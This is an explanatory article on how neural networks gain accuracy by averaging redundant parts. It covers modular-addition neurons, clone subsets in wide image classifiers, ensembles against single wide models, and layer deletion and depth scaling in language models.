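All the sums here wrap around. With p = 23 and inputs of 15 and 12, the scores in units of aN/2 are:

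| Answer | Where it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 + 12 (correct) | 10.5 |
| 7 | 15 + 15 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 12 + 12 | 4.75 |
| each of the other 20 | | −1 |

The network gives the right answer, but it also gives substantial scores to two wrong ones, which come from adding each input to itself. If the two inputs are equal, all three sums are the same, and the correct answer scores 22.

The false peaks come from the common factor, which has a geometric meaning. The frequency assigns x and y each an angle, and so a point on a circle. A neuron of this kind in effect works with the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint's direction from the centre gives the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the points are. If they are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Zhong and colleagues had already identified this as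 the weakness of the Pizza method.

The factor equals ½ + ½ cos(ω(x − y)). The constant term preserves the signal, but multiplying the signal by the cosine term produces two new waves, one that peaks at 2x and one that peaks at 2y. Neither wave depends on the phase φ, so every neuron of a given frequency makes the same error, and balancing the phases cannot cancel it. Including every frequency doesn't help either, because it sharpens the false peaks as well as the true one.

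The false peaks are therefore a shared error, like the part of the variance that averaging leaves unchanged. If the phases were independent random draws instead of perfectly balanced, the formula for a single vote implies that, with 46 neurons per frequency, the phase errors left in each answer's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the table's units. Four times as many neurons would halve that figure, but the false peaks would still score 4.75.

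The correct answer wins because it leads the false peaks by 5.75 units. Without them it would lead by 11.5, so the shared error halves the margin. The probability that the network gives to the correct answer depends on the size of the unit, aN/2. It is about 27% if aN/2 is 0.2 and 99.3% if aN/2 is 1. Training can bring this probability close to 100% by increasing the weights, even though the false peaks stay nearly half as high as the true one.

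A different kind of diversity can remove the false peaks. All the neurons in this network share the error only because each one uses the same input weights for both numbers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analysed a network in which each neuron has separate input weights for x and y, with independent phases. They proved that a neuron's average vote for an answer then depends only on how far that answer is from the correct sum, so there are no false peaks. The part of the factor that produced them now contains the difference between the two phases, which varies from neuron to neuron and averages out.

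### Testing the explanation

He and colleagues tested the roles of frequency and phase in networks with 128 neurons and the same value of a throughout. They measured the cross-entropy loss, for which giving all 23 answers the same probability would score 3.14. In one set of networks, the phases covered the full circle but some frequencies were missing:

| Frequencies present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | all 11 |
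|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The number of neurons was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from making them more varied. A loss of 1.64 means a typical probability of about 19% for the right answer, and a loss of 0.029 means about 97%. The tiny loss that remains with all 11 frequencies is roughly what the false peaks should cause. By the formula, their scores are about 33 points below the correct answer's score, which implies a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

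Another set of networks had all the frequencies, but their phases covered only an arc of the circle. The middle row below, derived from the balance condition, gives the share of the larger error term, 2 cos(ωj + 2φ), that remains when many neurons are spread evenly over the arc.

| Arc covered by the phases | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° | 360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger error term remaining | 76% | 23% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
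| Loss | 4.82 | 0.002 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

When the phases were bunched into an arc of 72°, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, because its neurons made similar errors and the sum amplified them. Spreading the phases more widely did not always help. An arc of 288° gave a higher loss than one of 216°. The doubled phases are slightly less balanced over the wider arc, so by the balance condition the errors cancel less well.

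He and colleagues also trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function. It fell to 4.1% with plain x and to 3.6% with x³, which is about chance.

Balanced phases explain this result too. When two neurons' phases differ by 180°, their input totals are equal and opposite, but their output waves are identical because doubling 180° gives a full turn. If the function gives opposite results for opposite inputs, as x and x³ do, the two votes cancel completely and the signal disappears along with the errors. The votes add up if the function gives the same result for both inputs, as x² does. ReLU is the average of x and the absolute value of x, so the x part cancels and the network uses the absolute value part. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained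 networks with different functions from the start. Squaring and ReLU could lead to good results on new pairs, while x and tanh, which also gives opposite results for opposite inputs, did poorly.

### How far the result reaches

The proof assumes an idealized network that uses squaring, has the same number of neurons for every frequency and balances the phases exactly. The test with replaced functions supports using squaring to analyse a network trained with ReLU. But He and colleagues report that training with squaring is often unstable, because a few neurons grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The equal wave heights that the proof assumes come from training with ReLU.

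Another limitation is that the main network was trained on every pair of numbers, so its perfect accuracy is not evidence that it would work on new inputs. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs. The network first memorized them. Each neuron already had a dominant frequency at that stage, but it was mixed with small amounts of others, and the network failed on every pair it had not seen in either order. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights throughout training, then removed most of the extra frequencies, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

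The same mechanism works for some related tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to adding lists of numbers position by position, with each position modulo an odd number. The false peaks also appear in this task when the two inputs share their weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of more than two numbers, where each neuron again has one frequency and every frequency is present. Its proof uses 8 neurons per frequency to add two numbers and 128 to add four, though the true minimum may be lower.

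All of these networks have only two layers and a task with an exact answer. Other designs use fewer frequencies, even on modular addition. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more layers, or with trainable vectors instead of fixed codes for the input numbers, learn far fewer frequencies than are available. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that its two networks, trained on addition modulo 31, relied on a small set of frequencies. With fewer frequencies, the correct answer has a smaller lead over the others, and fewer frequencies remain to compensate if one is lost.

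## Redundant neurons in wide networks

For the arithmetic network, a formula separates each neuron's signal from its error. Nobody has such a formula for a network that recognizes photographs, but researchers can delete some of its neurons and measure how much worse its answers become. Deleting half of the neurons should make the answers only a little noisier if they all estimate the same thing with independent errors, but if they compute different things, the remaining neurons cannot replace the deleted ones.

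### Keeping a random subset

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran this test on the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. As in the arithmetic network, the logits are weighted sums of these neurons' activity. The team set all but a random subset of the neurons to zero and measured the test error, the share of new images that the network gets wrong. They did not retrain anything, so the remaining neurons kept their original weights. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

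Test error fell as the subsets grew, and its behaviour changed at a threshold that depended on the task:

| Task | Neurons in the last layer | Threshold | Layer width ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

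Excess error is the test error minus a limit, the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. Above the threshold, the excess error was proportional to one over the square root of the subset's size, so four times as many neurons halved it. A subset above the threshold also did about as well as a complete network trained with that many neurons in its last layer. Below the threshold, the error rose much faster as the subsets shrank.

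The square-root decline is weaker evidence of independent errors than it looks. Doimo and colleagues infer independence from it because the typical error of an average of n independent measurements falls in the same way. But test error measures the share of wrong answers, and a little random noise in the logits corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. The excess error should therefore fall as 1/n, like the variance. Doimo and colleagues mention earlier work that found this faster rate in networks trained without weight decay. The activity of the neurons provides better evidence.

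### Groups that copy each other

Subsets above the threshold shared three properties. They still classified almost every training image correctly. A linear map from a subset's activity could reconstruct the activity of all the neurons in the layer almost perfectly, so the subset contained nearly all the layer's information. Finally, the small errors in this reconstruction were nearly uncorrelated between neurons.

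Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. Each clone holds everything the layer has extracted from the image, plus its own noise. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2022), returns to the experiment and explains that the number of clones in a layer is its width divided by the threshold. The averaging is therefore over groups of neurons, and a layer of 1,024 neurons gets the benefit of averaging about five estimates. The count is rough. In another analysis, the team put the thresholds for the two photograph tasks at 64 and 128, which would give eight clones each.

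Below the threshold, the reconstruction errors were large and strongly correlated because the neurons in a small subset carried different features. If no neuron in the subset responds to wheels, the map will mispredict every deleted neuron that does, and on the same images. Adding a neuron to a small subset often supplies a missing feature, which helps much more than another noisy copy of a feature already present. At this scale, each neuron contributes a different part of the representation, and only larger groups of neurons act as separate estimates of the same whole.

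The layer's neurons are redundant because its activity varies in few independent ways. Doimo and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension, at 2 for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. Widening the layer hardly changes this number, so extra neurons mostly encode information that the layer already contains.

### When the groups form

Clones appeared in wide networks only when the networks were trained with weight decay and the full network had reached zero error on its training images.

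Without weight decay, the same networks trained on CIFAR-10 had reconstruction errors that stayed correlated throughout training. The excess error also no longer followed the square-root rule. In one of the two designs tested, it fell more steeply with subset size, so deleting neurons raised the error more than it would have under that rule.

The widest network that Doimo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had 8,192 neurons in its last layer but did not reach zero training error. It got about 8% of its training images wrong and showed none of the signs of redundancy. Even 4,096 of the neurons could not reconstruct the whole layer, and the correlation between the reconstruction errors did not fall during training. A layer that is very wide for CIFAR-10 can therefore be too narrow for a harder task.

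The width of the earlier layers matters as well. Widening only the last layer of a small network left its test error unchanged. When the team instead widened the rest of a network and kept its last layer at 128 neurons, test error kept falling. Subsets of about 16 neurons could then act as clones, compared with about 350 in the same design when the last layer's width wasn't fixed.

Clones also took time to form. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons did too, and the test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. The new clones may have caused that improvement, but the training step size was also shrinking towards zero at the time, which commonly reduces test error by itself.

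ImageNet networks also show redundancy under a less demanding test. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) took random subsets of neurons from the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new output layer for each subset on other image tasks. Many subsets did nearly as well as the full layer, though the result depended on the task and on how the original network was trained. Redundancy was greatest in a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The test is less demanding because new output weights can adapt to whatever information a subset has. Only Doimo and colleagues tested whether the network itself is averaging copies, by checking whether its existing weights work with fewer neurons.

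### The error that all the copies share

The network can still make many mistakes when its excess error is zero, because its test error then equals that of 20 networks combined, which is not zero. Averaging the networks does not remove the mistakes they have in common, which may come from their shared training images or design.

Clones within one network share even more of their errors. A subset that grows to include every neuron becomes the full network, so it cannot do better than that network. The widest network was wrong on about 18% of the CIFAR-100 test images, still more than the ensemble. The difference is error that all the clones in a network share but separately trained networks do not.

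The nearly uncorrelated reconstruction errors do not contradict this, because they are measured by comparing neurons with one another, not with the right answer. If the whole layer represents a photograph of a wolf as a dog, every clone does too, and the linear map reproduces the mistake with no reconstruction error. In terms of the variance formula, the experiment shows that the independent part of the error averages away, but it cannot measure the shared part.

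### Splitting a network into sub-networks

Three years earlier, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) had measured mistakes directly in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*. They wanted to know why large networks do well on small, noisy datasets that they can memorize completely. Random forests do well on such datasets by averaging trees that make different mistakes on new data, so Olson and colleagues looked for a similar ensemble inside a single network.

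Their networks had ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Because the networks answered yes-or-no questions, each had a single logit, a weighted sum over the last 100 neurons. The team divided each neuron's weight among several sub-networks so that the sub-networks' outputs added up exactly to the original logit. Each sub-network could use only a random half of the neurons and had to classify every training example correctly. The team used linear programming, a standard technique, to search for weights that met all these conditions.

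In one example, a network was trained to identify points inside a circle from 400 training points, with 15% of the labels outside the circle deliberately wrong. The search found eight sub-networks, which classified 79% to 82% of new points correctly, compared with 85% for the full network. The average correlation between the sub-networks' errors was 0.6. If the variance formula applied exactly, the eight sub-networks would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, ten sub-networks had a correlation of about 0.25, so by the same formula they would be equivalent to about three independent ones.

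The full network was not always more accurate than its sub-networks. On a set of Australian credit applications, the best of ten sub-networks was about 6% more accurate on average. This comparison favours the sub-networks because Olson and colleagues picked the best one by its test score, and the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck.

A larger doubt is whether the sub-networks are parts of the network or products of the search. The linear program can return any set of weights that meets the conditions, and a wide layer has many possible sets. Two sub-networks also share 25 of the 100 neurons on average, though each can give a shared neuron a different weight. Still, the conditions were hard enough to meet that the search found no solution for some networks with few hidden layers. The sub-networks' errors also differed measurably on new data, which the conditions did not guarantee.

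The two studies also differ on weight decay. Doimo and colleagues found that clones need it, while Olson and colleagues identified their sub-networks without using it. This difference probably arises because the linear program chose new weights for each sub-network. As with the retrained output layers, this shows that the information is redundant, but not that any large random group of neurons already works alone.

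### One wide network or several narrow ones

If a wide network is in effect an ensemble of copies, it should perform about as well as an actual ensemble of narrower networks with the same total number of weights. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) supports this prediction. It analyses simplified networks in which the hidden neurons are random and only the output weights are trained. One network with M times as many neurons has about the same variance as an ensemble of M small ones, because both divide the variance of a small network by M. In the paper's tests on ordinary networks, ensembles and larger single networks also performed about equally well.

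Other experiments found a clear advantage for ensembles. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared a standard CIFAR-100 network with an ensemble of sixteen separately trained networks, each a quarter as wide. The single network classified 80.6% of test images correctly, and the ensemble 82.5%. Ensembles also did better with another type of image network and with a small translation model, except at the smallest sizes, where a single network was best. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) likewise found that several medium-sized networks could beat a single network of the same total size.

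An ensemble of small networks can have as many weights as one wide network but many more neurons, because most weights connect one layer's neurons to the next layer's, so their number grows with the square of the width. In the CIFAR-100 test, the single network had 640 neurons in its last layer, while the sixteen small ones had 160 each, or 2,560 in total. If the threshold of about 200 neurons carries over to this very similar design, the wide network had room for about three clones, and each small network was nearly large enough to be one. The ensemble therefore had far more estimates to average, and separate training made their errors less alike.

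The result reverses when the networks rarely or never see the same example twice. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths this way on image and text tasks. The part of the error that depends on the random starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width, as it would if wider networks averaged more copies. But even a large ensemble of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. Narrow networks all learn some parts of the task more slowly, so averaging them does not correct this weakness.

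Repeated training on the same examples can explain most of this disagreement. It makes networks pick up accidents of the data, and separately trained networks pick up different ones, which averaging removes. Networks trained on fresh data have less of this error, so bias matters more. Vyas and colleagues saw this shift when they trained repeatedly on images with half of the labels wrong, and some ensembles of narrower networks then beat ensembles of wider ones. Width therefore both adds copies to average and lets the network learn things that no number of narrow networks would learn.

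### Ensembles of language models

Recent experiments with language models fit the same pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of text. Their best single models made 8 or 16 passes over this text, depending on model size, and the largest needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. When weight decay was tuned for each size, larger models were always better, but the trend suggested that their cross-entropy loss would not fall below 3.43, however large they were. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, the corresponding limit was 3.34. An ensemble of just three of these models already beat the limit for a single model.

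The ensemble's excess loss fell roughly as one over the number of models. Separately trained models would show this rate if they were noisy copies of one another, but also if each had learned different features of the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing a theory in which a single network tends to learn one useful feature and ignore others that would also work. In support of this, the models that worked best in a large ensemble were not the best individually. With more passes through the data and less weight decay, the loss that the ensemble approached as models were added fell to 3.27.

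When Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and beat the 3.43 limit. So the single models were large enough to do better, but ordinary training on the text did not lead them to the better solution.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found a larger gap with 100 million tokens and up to 40 passes. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide with the same total number of weights, which means the ensemble's typical probability for the correct token was about 17% higher. The models were trained without weight decay, which probably put the large model at a disadvantage, since the largest models in the other study needed a lot of it. But the comparison used the best point in each training run, so the gap does not come only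 from training the large model for too long.

Without such heavy repetition, a single larger model usually still does better than an ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and triples of language models with single models of the same total size. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew. The gain from averaging falls with model size more slowly than the rest of the avoidable error, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually do better, though this extends the trends beyond the sizes they tested. Some ensembles already had a lower loss on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the models disagreed more.

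### Neurons inside language models

There is little direct evidence on whether a language model's neurons form clones. The conditions Doimo and colleagues identified suggest that clones usually would not form. A model that reads its training text about once never comes close to zero training error, because many next words cannot be predicted with certainty.

The nearest equivalent to the deletion experiment used embeddings, the vectors in which language models summarize a text. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random entries from the embeddings of six models. Removing half of the entries reduced performance by less than 10% across 26 search and classification tasks. They report similar results for the vectors that large language models use to predict the next token. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic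 Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that it made no important difference whether the entries kept were the first ones or a random selection.

These results show that the entries overlap in what they encode, but overlap is only one sign of a clone. A small drop in performance does not show whether the entries' errors are independent, or whether the model gains accuracy by adding the entries together. The entries are also not all interchangeable, because the order in which they are removed makes a difference. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) ranked the dimensions of language models' output vectors by their influence on token probabilities. Removing the least influential 30% to 40% did little harm to the models' text, but when the most influential were removed first, quality dropped sharply from the start.

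## Averaging across the layers of a language model

The neurons in a layer work in parallel, but the layers of a network work in sequence, each taking its input from what the earlier ones have produced. A mistake in one layer therefore carries into every later layer. Residual connections also add each layer's output directly to a running total that the network uses to compute its answer, so a deep network could work partly as a sequence of dependent steps and partly as a group of components whose errors average out.

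### Paths through a residual network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued for the crowd. They studied residual networks, the image classifiers from which transformers inherited the running total. Each block of such a network computes something from the total and adds the result to it. With an input y₀ and three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃, the steps are:

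y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

A signal can go through each block or skip it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. If the blocks were linear, the output would split into exactly eight terms:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁y₀ + f₂y₀ + f₃y₀ + f₂f₁y₀ + f₃f₁y₀ + f₃f₂y₀ + f₃f₂f₁y₀

Of the eight paths through three blocks, one skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths. Real blocks are not linear, so applying f₃ to a sum does not give the same answer as applying it to each part and adding the results. The eight paths therefore describe the routes a signal can take, but they do not produce eight separate outputs.

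Older image networks had no running total and therefore only one path. When Veit and colleagues removed any single layer from VGG, a 15-layer network of this kind, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance. When they removed a single block from a 54-block residual network, accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop if the block was one of the few that shrink the image. Removing more blocks or swapping random pairs of them raised the error rate gradually. The network was wrong on about 20% of images with ten blocks removed, compared with about 6% when intact.

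Because the decline was gradual, Veit and colleagues compared the network to an ensemble, which also loses accuracy gradually as members are removed. Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves only one in 1,024 of the paths, but a larger share of the short paths survives. By their formula, 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, compared with 1.5% of those through 17 blocks and 0.04% of those through 27, the most common length.

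Training also depends mainly on short paths. It adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. In the 54-block network, nearly all of the gradient that reached the input came along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues trained another copy with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which excluded the longest paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, which is not a significant difference.

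The balance between short and long paths changes during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) analysed simplified residual networks with mathematics that physicists developed for disordered magnets. In their model, the paths that matter most to the loss are about β/(1 + β) times as long as the full depth, where β grows with the size of the weights. Common starting weights put β below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at first. Training then increases the scale of the blocks' outputs, which raises β. At β = 2, the dominant paths cover two thirds of the depth. Littwin and Wolf saw the scales grow as predicted in a small ten-layer network, though they acknowledge that some of the theory's assumptions do not hold in real networks.

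The paths do not make independent errors, because they share blocks. In the three-block network, f₃ lies on four of the eight paths, so a fault in f₃ affects half of them. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each block adds an independent error to every path through it. Two random paths through a 54-block network each go through about 27 blocks and share about 13.5 of them, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.5. The ceiling of 1/ρ is then 2, so averaging all 18 quadrillion paths would be no better than averaging two independent ones. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and Littwin and Wolf point to the "obvious dependencies" between paths. The blocks are better candidates for the members of a crowd, since each has its own weights.

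### Deleting and swapping layers

Language models tolerate similar damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, in four GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In this experiment and the ones below, a layer usually means an attention layer together with its MLP layer. When the changes were away from the two ends of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust.

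Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability over a great many tokens instead of favouring a few. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in Pythia models but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. GPT-2 was also more robust in general, possibly because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Another possible reason is that each GPT-2 layer holds fewer weights, so deleting one removes less.

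In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This counts against a strict chain, in which the second layer depends on the first. It doesn't show whether the layers make similar estimates or different contributions, because order doesn't matter when averaging estimates or adding contributions. The result may simply mean that each layer changes the stream so little that its neighbour receives nearly the same input in either order.

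Lad and colleagues propose that language models process a token in four overlapping stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers add information about meaning but make little progress towards choosing the next token. From about the midpoint, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and Lad and colleagues call this stage "prediction ensembling". In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them, and adjust the final probabilities. The same general pattern appeared in Phi, a family of models from Microsoft. The stages are averages over many tokens, so particular kinds of token may follow a different course.

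To test the ensembling stage, the team looked at words that end in "-ing". They picked 32 active neurons that push token scores up or down and trained simple classifiers to predict from the neurons' activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat every classifier that used one, and some were more accurate than the model itself. The comparison with the model favors the classifiers, because they only had to answer yes or no. Using several neurons may help because their errors cancel or because each neuron responds to different clues in the text, and a classifier with trained weights benefits from both.

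### Three accounts of depth

Tolerance of layer deletion does not explain why deeper models make better predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible explanations. The first is composition, in which each layer builds on the last to compute something a shallower network cannot, for example by going from grammar to meaning to reasoning. The second is smooth refinement, in which the layers move the stream's vector along a smooth curve from the input to the answer, and a deeper network follows the curve more closely because it takes smaller steps. The third is averaging, in which every layer makes a noisy estimate of the same overall change and adds a fraction of that estimate to the stream.

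| Account | What more layers bring | Expected updates to the stream | Expected loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | New kinds of computation | Early layers keep the same role; simple inputs settle early | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | Smaller steps along one curve | Small, with neighbouring updates in similar directions | About 1/depth³ |
| Averaging | More estimates of the same change | Small, with neighbouring updates in different directions | About 1/depth |

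Liu and colleagues first measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream's vector. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between made much smaller turns of similar size. The vectors for the remaining 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle of the network. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller turns, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Composition would not predict this, because adding stages of processing should not shrink the turns made by existing stages. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families behaved similarly.

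Neighbouring layers' updates pointed in only weakly related directions, which is evidence against a smooth curve. This is also a problem for the averaging explanation, because layers that estimate the same change should share a signal that makes their updates point in somewhat similar directions. If the directions are nearly unrelated, either each layer's estimate is mostly noise or the layers are doing different things.

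The second line of evidence is the loss. Liu and colleagues split it into four parts:

loss = A/widthᵃ + B/depthᵇ + C/dataᶜ + L₀

Width is the number of entries in the stream's vector, data is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large width, depth and data became. They fitted the formula to 203 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and data. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently. The fitted formula was off by 0.4% on average and was equally accurate on results they held back from the fit.

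An exponent of 1 means that doubling the depth halves B/depth, while the other three parts of the loss stay the same. The evidence for this exponent is weaker than the close fit suggests. Deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, which makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02. This small variation is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty of 0.3 in the main fit, so it is safer to use the larger uncertainty. An exponent of 3 is still far outside that range.

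### From independent errors to 1/depth

The averaging account leads to an exponent of 1 by the same reasoning as the variance formula. Suppose a network has n layers and each one estimates the whole change that the stream needs. Each layer adds 1/n of its estimate, so the contributions sum to an average. If layer i makes an error eᵢ, the error in the final vector is:

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², their average over n layers has variance σ²/n, so the typical error in the final vector shrinks as 1/√n. When this error is small, the excess loss is proportional to its square, because the loss function is flat at its minimum and curves upward on either side. The excess loss therefore falls as 1/n, in inverse proportion to depth.

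Averaging does not reduce the layers' errors when they are fully aligned. When the errors are partly correlated, the excess loss is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, as in the variance formula. Going from 12 to 48 layers cuts the excess loss by 75% when the errors are independent but by only 32% when ρ is 0.1.

Smooth refinement has a different source of error. Each of the n layers takes a straight step of length 1/n along a curve and misses the curve by an amount proportional to 1/n². If these errors are independent, their total is about √n times a single error, which is proportional to 1/n^1.5. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/n³. If the errors all point in the same direction, their total is proportional to 1/n and the loss to 1/n².

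Liu and colleagues tested these predictions in networks where they controlled what the layers had to learn. They built a 128-layer "teacher" network with random weights and trained "students" of 6 to 48 layers to reproduce its output probabilities. The students were as wide as the teacher, so only their depth limited how well they could match it. In one version, all the teacher's layers had identical weights, which made its vector follow a smooth curve. In the other, every layer had its own random weights, and the vector moved like a random walk. A shallower student cannot follow a random walk step by step, but each of its layers can learn a rough version of the teacher's whole change.

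With independent teacher layers, the depth exponent stayed close to 1. These students' updates, like those in language models, were even in size, shrank as 1/depth and pointed in unrelated directions. With a smooth teacher, the exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged. Giving the students a more accurate way of stepping along a curve raised the smooth teacher's exponent to about 4 but left the exponent for independent layers near 1, because independent layers provide no curve to follow.

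### Other explanations for the same exponent

The experiments make averaging plausible in language models, but other processes can also produce an exponent of 1, including smooth refinement with incomplete training. Early in training, students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1, because errors in learning each step outweighed the errors from taking too few steps. This phase lasted longest when the teacher gave most of its probability to a few answers. Language models could be in the same phase, because ordinary text often allows only a few likely next tokens and developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling. A language model's neighbouring updates have weakly related directions, which is evidence against smoothness but not conclusive, because even students of the smooth teacher made updates that were far from parallel.

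Layers with different jobs could also produce the exponent. Suppose that the first layer removes 1/2 of the avoidable loss, the second removes 1/6, the third 1/12, and layer k removes 1/(k(k + 1)). After n layers, exactly 1/(n + 1) of the avoidable loss remains. Each layer handles a separate part of the problem, starting with the most valuable, and no errors cancel. In the simplest version of this example, adding layers should not shrink the changes that earlier layers make, which conflicts with the measured updates. But a deeper network could divide the same jobs more finely among its layers, so that each layer makes a smaller change.

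The fit also cannot reveal errors that all the layers share. By the formula above, these errors add the same amount to the loss at any depth, so they are included in the constant L₀. A depth exponent of 1 is therefore compatible with a large shared error, because the exponent describes only how the depth-dependent part of the loss shrinks.

Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different jobs and average their errors only within a group. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a 36-layer Pythia model should complete with "Seattle". They scrambled the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restored the original stream at one position after one layer and checked whether "Seattle" became likely again. Restoring the stream at the landmark's name helped in an early group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" helped in a later group.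 In published results for other models, the groups cover similar fractions of the network, which suggests that deeper models have larger groups rather than more groups.

Liu and colleagues think the uneven recovery from layer to layer within a group suggests noisy, redundant storage. That part of their inference is weak. The stream is a running total, so restoring it after layer 10 restores the combined output of layers 1 to 10. Recovery at many neighbouring layers may just mean that one layer added the information and it stayed in the stream. The experiment also used only one sentence, and the five smaller models they tried gave "Seattle" too little probability to be informative.

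### How language models use their depth

In larger models, layers in the second half of the network contribute to the answer largely independently of one another, while those in the first half depend more on each other. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, mostly while it worked on mathematical word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the output of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, although these layers mattered about as much to the final prediction.

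The second half of the network resembles a crowd more than any other part does, but its layers share a source of error in the stream that the first half has built. If the first half has represented the question wrongly, the later layers will tend to make the same mistake. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers just after the midpoint begin to strengthen what is already in the stream, whereas much of the first half tends to erase it. Strengthening an answer justifiably raises the model's confidence if the answer is correct, but would make the model overconfident if it is wrong.

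The second half of the layers works mainly on predicting the next token. When Csordás and colleagues skipped these layers for the earlier part of a text, predictions later in the text barely changed. They also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Soon after the midpoint, the five most likely tokens began to match the model's final top five, and from then on the layers mostly adjusted probabilities.

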